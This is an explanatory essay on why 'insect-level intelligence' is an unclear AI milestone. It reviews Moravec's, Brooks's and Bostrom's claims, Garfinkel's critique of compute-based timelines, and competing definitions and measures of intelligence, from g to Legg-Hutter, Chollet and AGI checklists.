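# Defining intelligence and consciousness, and why "insect-level intelligence" is an unclear benchmark

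## Who has said that machines reached the level of an insect, and what did they mean?

Insect-level intelligence is a supposed milestone in artificial intelligence at which a machine equals an insect in intelligence. Intelligence here means roughly the ability to reach goals or solve problems across varied situations, although researchers disagree about the definition. Since the 1980s, roboticists, philosophers and forecasters have announced that machines had reached this milestone or were close to it, and some have used it to predict when machines will match people. People often confuse intelligence with consciousness, but whether insects or machines are conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be one, is a separate question.

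The phrase matters mostly because of an argument about timing. According to this argument, computers have recently reached the computing power of an insect's nervous system, and AI programs have recently begun to behave about as intelligently as insects. A given level of intelligence therefore seems to appear at about the time computers have the matching power, so we shouldn't be surprised if human-level intelligence appears once computers reach the power of a human brain, which may happen fairly soon. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, wrote in 2021 that he had often encountered this argument a few years earlier. He was commenting on Kokotajlo (2021), *Taboo "Outside View"*, a post urging forecasters to drop a vague label that covered several different methods.

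The argument depends on insect-level hardware and insect-level behaviour having arrived at about the same time. If the hardware arrived in 1960 and the behaviour in 1990, that would imply that software trails hardware by thirty years, and the forecast date for human-level AI would have to be correspondingly later. Setting these dates requires estimating how much an insect's nervous system computes and how intelligent an insect is.

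Neurons are cells in the nervous system that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. One neuron passes its signal to the next at a junction called a synapse, and a single human neuron may have thousands of synapses. Compute is the amount of calculation that a machine performs, or would have to perform to reproduce what a brain does. Researchers now measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or FLOP per second. Older texts use MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where one instruction is a small piece of work such as adding two ten-digit numbers. The difference between these units hardly matters for the rough comparisons below. Brains do not execute instructions, so any figure for a brain's compute is an estimate of how powerful a computer would have to be to do the same job.

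A benchmark is a fixed test or reference point for scoring and comparing systems. A working benchmark needs a defined quantity, a way of measuring it that would give two people the same answer, and a threshold. A spelling test meets these requirements if, for example, students must spell forty of fifty words correctly to pass. As it stands, "the intelligence of an insect" leaves all three undefined, and the threshold could be based on any of about a million known species.

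### Moravec's yardstick

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out the scale on which the early claims mostly rest. He started with the retina, the sheet of tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand it unusually well and programmers had already written software that does similar work. According to Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), the retina's circuits detect edges and movement in about a million regions of the image about ten times a second, for a total of 10 million detections a second. A well-written robot-vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so a computer would need more than 1,000 MIPS to do the retina's job.

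The rest is multiplication. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, according to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, so it should be worth about 100,000 times as much computing:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

That is 100 trillion instructions a second. The same reasoning gives about 50,000 MIPS per gram of nervous tissue, so one can estimate the computing power of any animal's brain from its weight.

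Moravec called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation", and the only outside check came from chess. The specialised chips in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3 million MIPS computer, or about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would match the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the match is weak evidence.

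Others immediately criticised weak points in the argument. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether computing power really sets the pace of AI. In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was a good basis for estimating the brain's computing power. The retina is highly optimised, very regular and has to be flat to work, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do far more computation in the same space. Sandberg also compared neuron counts, where Moravec had compared sizes. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would reduce the total to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's estimate too small, but by this arithmetic it was too large. A separate calculation, based on the wiring of the cortex, gave 10 billion MIPS.

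Moravec answered that weight or volume is a better guide than neuron count, since evolution can as easily build two small neurons as one twice the size. The retina might turn out to be denser in computation than the rest of the brain, which would make the estimate too high, or less dense, which would make it too low. This reply is reasonable but leaves the matter open. For the human brain alone, one short exchange produced figures from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS.

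Moravec's ratings of insects on this scale are no more consistent. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec put insect brainpower at 1 MIPS. Two years later, Moravec described robots with 10 MIPS as having the brainpower of "middling insects", but wrote elsewhere in the same article that the personal computers of 1999, which ran at some hundreds of MIPS, matched insect nervous systems. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) rated that year's personal computers, which ran at about 1,000 MIPS, as "just a match" for an insect. The insect's rating had risen a thousandfold in five years.

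Part of that spread may be legitimate, because insects differ so much in size. At 50,000 MIPS per gram, a honeybee's brain, which weighs about a milligram, would be equivalent to 50 MIPS, while 1 MIPS corresponds to a brain of 0.02 milligrams, closer to a fruit fly's than a bee's. Still, the spread makes the milestone hard to date. By Moravec's account, computer power for a given price doubled every eighteen months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. At those rates, a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings, shifts the arrival of "insect-level hardware" by ten to fifteen years.

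### What the machines did that was like an insect

Besides comparable hardware, the argument needs a machine that behaves like an insect, and Moravec wrote less about this. His book *Mind Children* (1988) has a chart of the computing power of various animals that places laboratory computers level with insects. The accompanying text likens the minds of the best machines of the day to those of insects rather than people, and forecasts that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years. The book does not compare any particular robot with any particular insect.

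The 2000 article is more specific. In it, Moravec compared robots from the previous half century to animals and other organisms. He ranked the electronic "tortoises" of about 1950, which circled a lighted hutch until their batteries ran low and then went in to recharge, with bacteria. Stanford University's Cart, one of the best machines of 1980, needed five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles, and he ranked it with slugs. The first robots he compared to insects were research robots of the early 1990s, which mapped and navigated corridors in real time. *Mind Children*, however, had already described the machines of the late 1980s as insect-like. That is compatible with the slug ranking for 1980 if robots improved a lot in between, but by Moravec's own account the computers available to robot researchers had barely changed in power over that decade.

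Moravec made the most specific comparison, using industrial robots that ran on 10 MIPS and followed a fixed route by a few hand-picked landmarks. A shifted bar code or a blocked corridor disrupted their navigation. He likened this to ants on scent trails, which can end up walking in a circle, and to moths that steer by the moon and get trapped by streetlights. The comparison is good, but it covers only how robots and insects fail. Similar failures are weak evidence about what each can do when nothing goes wrong, and insects can do a great deal besides follow a trail.

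By 2003 Moravec had changed his example again, and found "coordinated insectlike behavior" best displayed in RoboCup, an annual robot football tournament in which small machines chased a bright orange ball over a uniformly green field. At the first tournament, in 1997, finding the ball and pushing it was an achievement. A few years later the best teams could block and pass. "Insectlike" must refer here to something more general than a specific insect behavior, perhaps a group of simple agents reacting quickly to one another. Trail-following, corridor-mapping and football have little in common except that machines of the period could do them.

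Moravec thought that a lack of computing power had held these machines back. By his account, AI researchers were stuck at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because their budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. They went from using $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Once power began to climb, reaching over 100 MIPS in 1997, machines suddenly began reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country.

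Hanson objected that these successes came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they looked limited by processor speed. Those researchers had chosen areas where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and there was little reason to expect faster chips to help with that. Hanson added that if hardware sets the pace, one ought to fire nearly all AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec responded with a small model. In it, 1,000 researchers on ordinary workstations bring machines to human level in year 20. Ten researchers on supercomputers have the necessary hardware in year 14, but they cannot get through enough trial and error by then. So Moravec did allow for other bottlenecks, but held that computing power was the one that mattered in the conditions of the 1990s. The later success of large neural networks, which get much of their knowledge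 by training on huge amounts of data, has favoured Moravec on this point, regardless of the number one assigns to an insect.

### Brooks and the robots that came first

Moravec used insects as a mark on a scale, but Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to build artificial insects and then work up to something like a person.

The best known of the machines is Genghis, a six-legged walking robot of the late 1980s. Most robots of the time built an internal model of their surroundings, planned a route through it and then carried out the plan. Brooks left out the model and the planner. In his "subsumption architecture", many small modules run side by side, each linking a sensor reading fairly directly to a movement. The builder adds the modules in layers, first for standing, then for walking, then for coping with rough ground. In *Selling Nonapples*,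 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the approach, gives the typical example of a robot that lifts its leg higher when the leg hits an obstacle. The robot has no representation of the obstacle and no plan for getting round it.

Brooks had an evolutionary reason for starting at the level of insects. Life on Earth took some three billion years to produce animals that could move about and sense a changing world, and much less time to get from there to human beings. Brooks inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part, and that reasoning and language come fairly easily once a creature can do both. He also had a practical reason. A researcher who builds a complete creature and tests it in a real room cannot quietly simplify the problem, as one can with a program that works on a tidy description of a room.

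Moravec relied on the same idea when he used evolutionary time as a rough measure of engineering difficulty. By his estimate, robots had advanced in about 20 years from the level of the first nervous systems to that of guppies, which took evolution about 200 million years. He concluded that the remaining 350 million years should take about 35. But the time evolution took to produce an ability depends on how much it helped the animals that had it, as well as on how hard it is to build. Language models have also since become fluent without passing through an insect stage. This counts against the order in which Brooks expected abilities to emerge, though not against the observation that movement is hard, which is part of what people now call Moravec's paradox.

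Brooks made the most serious attempt of anyone discussed here to compare a machine with an insect, since insects were the design target. But the comparison was narrow, and as Garfinkel recalled, it rested mainly on legged walking and getting past obstacles. Brooks claimed that the robots showed important aspects of insect intelligence, or came close to it, but did not claim a full match. In the early 1990s Brooks turned to a humanoid robot, Cog, which Garfinkel took as a sign that Brooks thought the insect stage was close enough to finished.

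### Bostrom's two sentences

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the earliest date for the milestone, the 1970s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he wrote that the computers of that decade had computing power comparable to that of insects and that they "also achieved approximately insect-level intelligence."

The remark comes in the second half of the paper, in a section on why AI's past failures are no argument against its future success. Bostrom argued that AI stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s because the hardware was far too weak, and that human-equivalent hardware was now in sight. He gave no example of a 1970s program after the remark and named no insect. The next sentence is about the arrival of human-equivalent hardware. He did give a source for the hardware claim, a long quotation from Moravec that includes the figure of 1 MIPS.

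That figure is hard to reconcile with the first half of the paper, where Bostrom estimated the human brain's compute from its parts. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by about 5,000 synapses per neuron, about 100 signals a second per synapse, and about 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10^17 operations a second. He treated this as an upper bound and used Moravec's estimate of 10^14, or 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, as the lower bound.

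Nobody in this exchange seems to have done the same calculation for an insect. A honeybee has about a million neurons, so at 1,000 instructions per neuron per second its brain needs 1,000 MIPS, a thousand times what Bostrom attributed to the computers of the 1970s. With the upper-bound method, the shortfall is more than a millionfold, assuming that a bee's neurons have as many synapses as ours. Scaling by brain weight gives a lower figure, the 50 MIPS mentioned earlier, because a bee's neurons are much smaller than a person's. The figure falls to 1 MIPS only if we scale by weight and choose a very small insect. On most readings of Bostrom's numbers, then, the computers of the 1970s had not reached the level of an insect.

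None of this damages the paper's main argument, which doesn't depend on the insect comparison. The argument requires 1970s hardware to have been far less powerful than a human brain, and it was, by a factor of at least 100 million.

### The claim returns, about 2018 to 2020

In the late 2010s the phrase came back among people trying to forecast advanced AI, who used it in arguments about when such AI would arrive. As Garfinkel remembered it, the claim rested largely on loose analogies between insects and reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error from a reward signal. The people drawing the analogies did not yet know much about what insects do. Garfinkel named no one in particular and said this account might be mistaken.

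Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, wrote in about 2023 that learned programs for controlling robots "already seem to reach comparable competence to insects" with only hundreds of thousands of artificial neurons. He made the comparison to dispute a forecast that transformative AI had a very small chance of arriving by 2043. The forecasters reached that figure partly because they thought a computer would need 1 to 10 million operations to reproduce one firing of one synapse. Christiano argued that if they were right, a robot controller of that size should perform much worse than a nematode, a worm with a few hundred neurons. But such controllers can grasp objects and walk.

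This works well as an objection to that particular estimate, which is so extreme that even a loose comparison counts against it. The robots could be far less capable than an insect and still do better than someone who expected less than a worm would predict. It is much weaker support for the claim that machines and insects are equal, because Christiano says only "seem", and grasping and walking are a small part of what an insect does.

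| Who made the claim | When machines reached insect level | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | 1970s | Computing power, plus a general impression of the AI of the time |
| Moravec, *Mind Children*, 1988 | Late 1980s | Computing power, plus a general impression of the best machines |
| Brooks | Around 1990, nearly | Six-legged walking and getting past obstacles |
| Moravec, 2000 | Early 1990s for robots, 1999 for personal computers | Mapping corridors and following landmarks; computing power |
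| Moravec, 2003 | About 2003 | Robot football; computing power |
| Forecasters, as Garfinkel recalled them | About 2018 to 2020 | Agents trained by trial and error |
| Christiano, about 2023 | By about 2023 | Learned control of robots, such as grasping and walking |

### Garfinkel's criticism and the reply

Garfinkel thought that the insect argument had led people to shorten their forecasts too much. It was unclear what "insect-level" and "human-level" intelligence meant, or how to map an AI system's behaviour onto an insect's. Nobody had yet stated the argument precisely or checked it closely, so it could easily contain unnoticed mistakes. Bostrom, Moravec and Brooks were able people, and they had formed much the same impression of the AI of earlier decades, so anyone who has that impression now needs a reason to think it is more reliable this time.

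Another participant in the discussion replied that Garfinkel was taking old remarks too literally, and that "insect-level" had often been a vivid way of saying "pretty dumb". To this participant, Bostrom's sentence seemed to be a passing remark, since it came with no evidence that the programs were competent at anything and the argument around it did not need the comparison. A literal reading also made little sense because Bostrom was discussing neural networks and genetic algorithms, which need long training runs, and in the 1970s such runs were possible only for tiny networks. The participant thought Bostrom's main claim, that AI had been weak because computers were small, had held up well.

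The reply is convincing for Bostrom, and the paper supports it, but it is less convincing for the others. Garfinkel accepted that Bostrom's line might be a quip. He thought Moravec meant the comparison, though not in any exact sense, and that Brooks meant it entirely. That seems right, since Brooks organised a research programme around it.

The reply also weakens the argument about timing. If "insect-level" meant "not very clever", then people had observed weak programs running on weak computers, not insect-level intelligence arriving together with insect-level compute. That observation is some evidence that compute matters, but it gives no point on a scale from which to extrapolate to human beings.

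Garfinkel's strongest point is that the terms are unclear, and Moravec's own writings support it better than anything in the discussion does. Moravec is a careful author, yet his rating for an insect moves from 1 MIPS to 1,000, so "insect" doesn't specify a definite amount of computing power. Garfinkel's complaint about mapping holds up nearly as well. In each case, people compared machines with insects on a task machines had just learned to do (tracking a landmark, walking on six legs or pushing a ball), so the machines were bound to look respectable.

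The track record is weaker evidence than it first seems, because it consists of only three people's claims, and Bostrom took his hardware figure from Moravec. The conflicting dates also don't show that the most recent claim is false, since a machine could have matched some insect at some task in 1990 and another insect at a harder task in 2020. But the record does show that observers give the same verdict on very different machines, so the verdict can't reveal much about the machines themselves. A single graphics chip of 2018 could perform around 10 trillion operations a second, some ten million times the 1 MIPS of a 1970s research computer. A small trained controller needs only a fraction of that to run, though training it takes far more.

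The person who replied to Garfinkel agreed with much of this. They wrote that they had judged simulated robots to be at insect level from "very fuzzy evaluations" of how each moves, and that they knew about insects from videos and a few book chapters. They doubted that anyone could plausibly have called the robots of the 1990s insect-level. Garfinkel accepted in turn that the more carefully someone defines and tests the claim, the less the old cases should count against it. One such test already existed, a comparison of bees with an image classifier, and Garfinkel thought it looked good and clear at first glance. The other participant, who had brought it up, was less sure, and suspected that the same comparison, made in the 1990s, could already have put computer vision at a bee's level.

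## Why is there no agreed definition of intelligence?

People can agree on how a bee and a machine did on a test but disagree about whether the test measured intelligence, because the word has dozens of definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some of these definitions exclude insects. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, which a fly presumably lacks. But the AI researcher David Fogel considers any system intelligent if it adapts its behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments, which a fly does.

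Legg and Hutter thought the definitions had more in common than they seemed to. Most describe an individual that interacts with its surroundings, succeeds at some goal and adapts when the goal or the surroundings change. They condensed this into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a fly or a program.

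The definition is sensible, but anyone who wants to use it to score intelligence still has to decide which environments to include and how much weight to give each one. They also have to decide whether to credit what an agent can do now or how fast it learns, since a young child learns quickly but can do much less than an adult. People also disagree about whether to count the resources an agent uses. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the best use of limited resources, including time. A longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), leaves resources out. It argues that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Whether resources count matters a lot for insects, because their brains are very small.

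### The general factor in people

Psychologists found a way to measure intelligence without first defining it. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. To turn this observation into a measure, psychologists give many people several different tests and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. If all the correlations are positive, they find the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people. This sum, called the first principal component, is one standard way of calculating g, the general factor of intelligence.

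Suppose there are five tests and every pair has a correlation of 0.4. The first component then accounts for

(1 + 4 × 0.4) / 5 = 52%

of the variance, which is the statistician's measure of how widely scores spread. With five unrelated tests it would account for 20%, or one test's worth. The usual figure for people is 40 to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Scores on g also predict how people do at school and at work, and even their health.

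However, g describes differences within a group. One person's scores on five tests are not enough to calculate correlations between the tests. And if everyone's score on every test rose by 20 points, the correlations would not change. A person's score on g only gives their place among the others who took the tests. IQ works the same way, since test designers set the average of the reference group at 100.

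The g factor also does not explain why scores on different tests correlate. Krakauer distinguishes the well-established statistical pattern from the unestablished idea that a single mental capacity causes it. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, and that scores correlate because these samples overlap. Another theory is that abilities help one another develop as a child grows up.

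Even if general intelligence is a real capacity, it may not necessarily extend beyond the kinds of tasks humans can do. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) compares it with physical fitness. People who run fast probably also tend to swim and throw well, so one could calculate a general factor of fitness. But the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. The fitness factor would be based only on tasks that human bodies can do, just as intelligence tests contain only problems that human minds can handle.

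Researchers have reported evidence of a general factor of intelligence, or g, in mice, so bees could have one too. Measuring it would require testing a large number of bees on the same varied set of tasks. The scores would only rank bees against other bees. To rank a bee against a robot, both would have to take the same tests, and the result would depend largely on which tests were chosen.

### A general factor in AI models

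AI models are scored on the same tests, so it is possible to look for a general factor among them. Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, collected scores for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so the main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on each of five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science.

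The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, far more than in people. Part of this was because companies make newer models better at everything, which alone makes scores on different tests rise together over time. When Krakauer removed this trend, the figure fell to 77%. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found 66% in an analysis of 591 models.

The "fall" in the paper's title comes from comparing models released in different periods. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies starting to specialise after they had all followed the same recipe of larger models and more data. That is plausible, but with only seven models in each period, the drop could easily depend on which ones happened to have complete scores. Only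 four models from the next period had the scores needed. There were hints of a second factor separating hard reasoning from recall, but Krakauer says the data are too few to confirm it.

Between the two groups of seven, the average benchmark score rose from 59% to 80% while the general factor got weaker. Even if that weakening turns out to be noise, a strong general factor is not the same thing as high ability, so a weaker one does not mean that models are getting worse.

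It is also unclear what a general factor means in language models. The models learn from much the same text, and companies tune them with the well-known benchmarks in mind. Either could make scores rise together without any shared capacity for reasoning. Ilić and Gignac thought "achievement" was a better word than "intelligence" for what they had measured. An insect cannot be placed on this scale, because every test consists of written questions.

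### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on comparison with a group and would work for "humans, dogs, flies, robots" and disembodied programs, so they turned their one-sentence definition into a formula.

In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The reward replaces instructions, because some agents, such as dogs, can't be told the purpose of a test. An agent can earn a total reward of at most 1 in any environment. They made the range of environments as wide as they could, including every one that a computer could simulate.

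There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones. They measured the complexity of an environment by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where μ is an environment, K(μ) is its complexity, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, and Σ means adding up over all the environments. The chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score. It collects a high reward in one fairly complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. A crude program that merely keeps a table of which actions have paid off so far would beat it.

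The measure favours simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. A sensible person continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns should therefore do well on the measure.

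*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out a practical problem, which is that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A meadow with flowers, wind and spiders must take far more than 100 bits to describe, so an insect's score would come almost entirely from very simple environments unlike any its ancestors met. The same is true of people, and Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a human might not score very high compared with some learning programs.

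A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, this is the language of a "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching to another machine can change any program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. That hardly matters when measuring the complexity of long strings, but here each bit changes a program's weight by a factor of two, so a small change in length can reverse a ranking.

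If there are just two environments, with complexities of 2 and 4 bits, their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. Suppose agent A does badly in the first and perfectly in the second, while agent B does well in the first and badly in the second. On a different reference machine, the first environment could take 4 bits to describe and the second could take 2.

| | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/16 | Score with weights 1/16 and 1/4 |
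|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1125 | 0.2625 |
| Agent B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2125 | 0.10 |

B is nearly twice as intelligent as A on the first machine, but less than half as intelligent as A on the second. The agents are the same in both cases, and no program's length differs by more than two bits between the machines.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could shift in this way. They expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the reference machine was simple, but said that nobody had found an elegant way to choose one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that for any program, however stupid, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They choose a machine on which the simplest environment gives no further reward to an agent once it departs from what that program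 would do. On such a machine AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the original measure, can score close to the minimum.

The proof shows that mathematics alone can't settle who is more intelligent, because someone has to decide which machines are reasonable. The machines in the proof are contrived, so it doesn't show that two reasonable choices would disagree so wildly.

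Universal intelligence applies to a fly in principle, and it is the only one of the four kinds of definition here whose inventors intended it to. In practice, someone would have to choose a reference machine and decide what counts as the fly's actions, observations and rewards. They would also have to settle for a sample of environments, because no procedure can calculate K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a usable version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but for computer programs, which can be tested repeatedly. Animals are harder to test, because one that fails to work out what earns the reward looks just like one that cannot do the task. A test designed around human eyesight would also underrate animals such as rats, which learn some relationships much more easily by smell than in other ways.

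### Chollet's efficiency at learning

Universal intelligence scores an agent on how well it does, wherever its skill came from. Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought this was the wrong thing to measure. Developers can produce skill at a known task by building in the answers or training a program on enormous amounts of data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

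For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The full formula is long, but the contribution of each task comes down to

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

averaged over the ways training might go and then over all the tasks in some chosen range. Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. Skill is the level that the system reaches. The other terms all refer to the shortest program that would do the task well enough, and to how much of that program one could reconstruct from various sources.

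- Priors are the share of the program that the system already contains before training starts.
- Experience is the relevant information that training adds. It counts only what is new to the learner, so a quick learner isn't charged for lessons it no longer needs.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share that one still could not work out from the system's starting state together with the simplest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if doing what worked in training is enough to pass the test.

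In an example with made-up numbers, two learners reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs 0.3 of experience and the other 0.9. With value and skill set to 1, the first scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.25 and the second scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. A third system reaches the same skill with most of the solution built in, so its priors are 0.8, it needs only 0.1 of experience, and its generalisation difficulty is just 0.1. It scores 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11.

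The third system resembles an animal acting on instinct. A fly that can fly soon after leaving the pupa scores almost nothing for this on Chollet's measure, however hard flight is to engineer, because evolution supplied the ability in advance. What an insect learns from a few trials counts for much more. An insect could therefore score high on Legg and Hutter's measure and low on Chollet's, or the reverse, depending on how much of its behaviour is inborn.

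Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they also depend on the shortest possible programs. To compare two systems in practice, Chollet suggests choosing a range of tasks that both can learn, fixing a level of skill that both can reach, making sure they start with similar knowledge, and then seeing which needs less experience. A bee and a robot could in principle meet those conditions on a narrow task, but matching their starting knowledge would be the difficult part, because no one can list what evolution has built into a bee.

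Even then, the result would hold only for the tasks chosen. Chollet accepts this limit and rejects Legg and Hutter's hope of a single scale for everything. He argues that human tasks are the only range we can yet assess meaningfully, so AI researchers should openly measure a human kind of intelligence. He offers his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the "one true" definition.

To put the idea into practice, Chollet designed a set of coloured-grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI. The solver sees a few examples of a rule and has to apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on one version in late 2024. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025) doubted that this showed much intelligence. The rules combine a small set of basic operations, and a solver can check any guess against the examples, so it can succeed by trying huge numbers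 of combinations. They put the computing cost of o3's run at about $346,000. Chollet's main formula leaves out the amount of computing used, although his paper mentions computing and energy as other kinds of efficiency that could be counted, and counting them would greatly favour insects.

Pfister and Jud proposed a definition under which an agent is more intelligent if it achieves more diverse goals, in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. They did not say how to weigh these four things against one another. They also discuss the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which help explain why weighting is a recurring problem. The theorems show that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so one method can be better than another only on some selection of problems. Pfister and Jud respond by considering only worlds that contain regularities,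 which is reasonable because an agent can learn nothing in a world without them. But flowers and chess both contain regularities, and the theorems provide no basis for choosing between them.

### Profiles of human abilities

The last approach uses psychology to choose its problems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the full range of mental tasks people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its level in each. To make this measurable, they relied on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities that came out of the research on g. It has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

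Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten areas and made each worth up to 10%, so a total of 100% would mean AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, both now superseded.

| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
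| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The profile is more informative than the total. It shows that GPT-5 matched an educated adult in mathematics but could not form lasting new memories, an odd combination by human standards. Another strength is that the list of areas comes from earlier research. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares AGI definitions, notes that this stops anyone from declaring success on a favourable subset. It also finds that a system could cover many areas without being able to cope with new conditions, and that the definition does not make clear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

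The total is much more open to dispute. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new from one session to the next deserves to be called generally intelligent, whatever it scores elsewhere. With equal weights, a complete lack of memory storage lowers the total by only 10 points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean would give both models zero, because it multiplies the scores together before taking a root, and a single zero makes the whole product zero.

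It is also unclear what intelligence tests measure outside our own species. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, points out that a human intelligence test assumes a human test-taker. A large vocabulary is a sign of intelligence in a child because bright children tend to pick up more words, but in a language model it reflects how the designers built and trained it. So equal scores on the same test need not indicate the same ability.

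This kind of definition is the least suitable of the four for an insect. The human scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues adapted includes abilities an insect might be good at, but they left those out because they were interested in digital systems. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the six they dropped from a list of sixteen were physical or sensory abilities, including smell, touch, the sense of movement and physical coordination. The remaining abilities give a lot of weight to reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge, where any insect would get zero. It might score something on vision, speed or memory if someone rewrote the tests. Ants can remember visual patterns and use them to retrace a path to food, so they might well beat GPT-5 at storing long-term memories. But a total of a few per cent would only show how little an ant resembles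 an educated adult.

Different weights can give very different scores. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory of human abilities but gives half of its score for generality to sensing and moving, and the other half to the average of four kinds of reasoning. Each area gets 0, 0.5 or 1. A fly that got full marks for sensing and moving and none for reasoning would score 0.5, and so would a chatbot without a body that got the reverse. If all five areas counted equally, the chatbot would score 0.8 and the fly 0.2. The results differ only because the weights reflect different opinions about how much sensing and moving matter.

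### Do we need a definition at all?

One could reply that scientists often make progress without agreed definitions. People used thermometers for more than two centuries before William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a temperature scale in 1848 that did not depend on the properties of any particular substance. Biologists have learned a great deal about living things while still disagreeing about how to define life.

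The example of temperature supports part of the reply. Early thermometers with different liquids did not agree perfectly, but they nearly always agreed about which of two baths was hotter. That gave physicists good reason to think the thermometers were all measuring one thing, even before they could say what it was. Human intelligence is similar. According to Krakauer, when researchers calculate g from independently devised sets of tests, the results correlate at above 0.95. Psychologists therefore can and do study human intelligence without agreeing on a definition.

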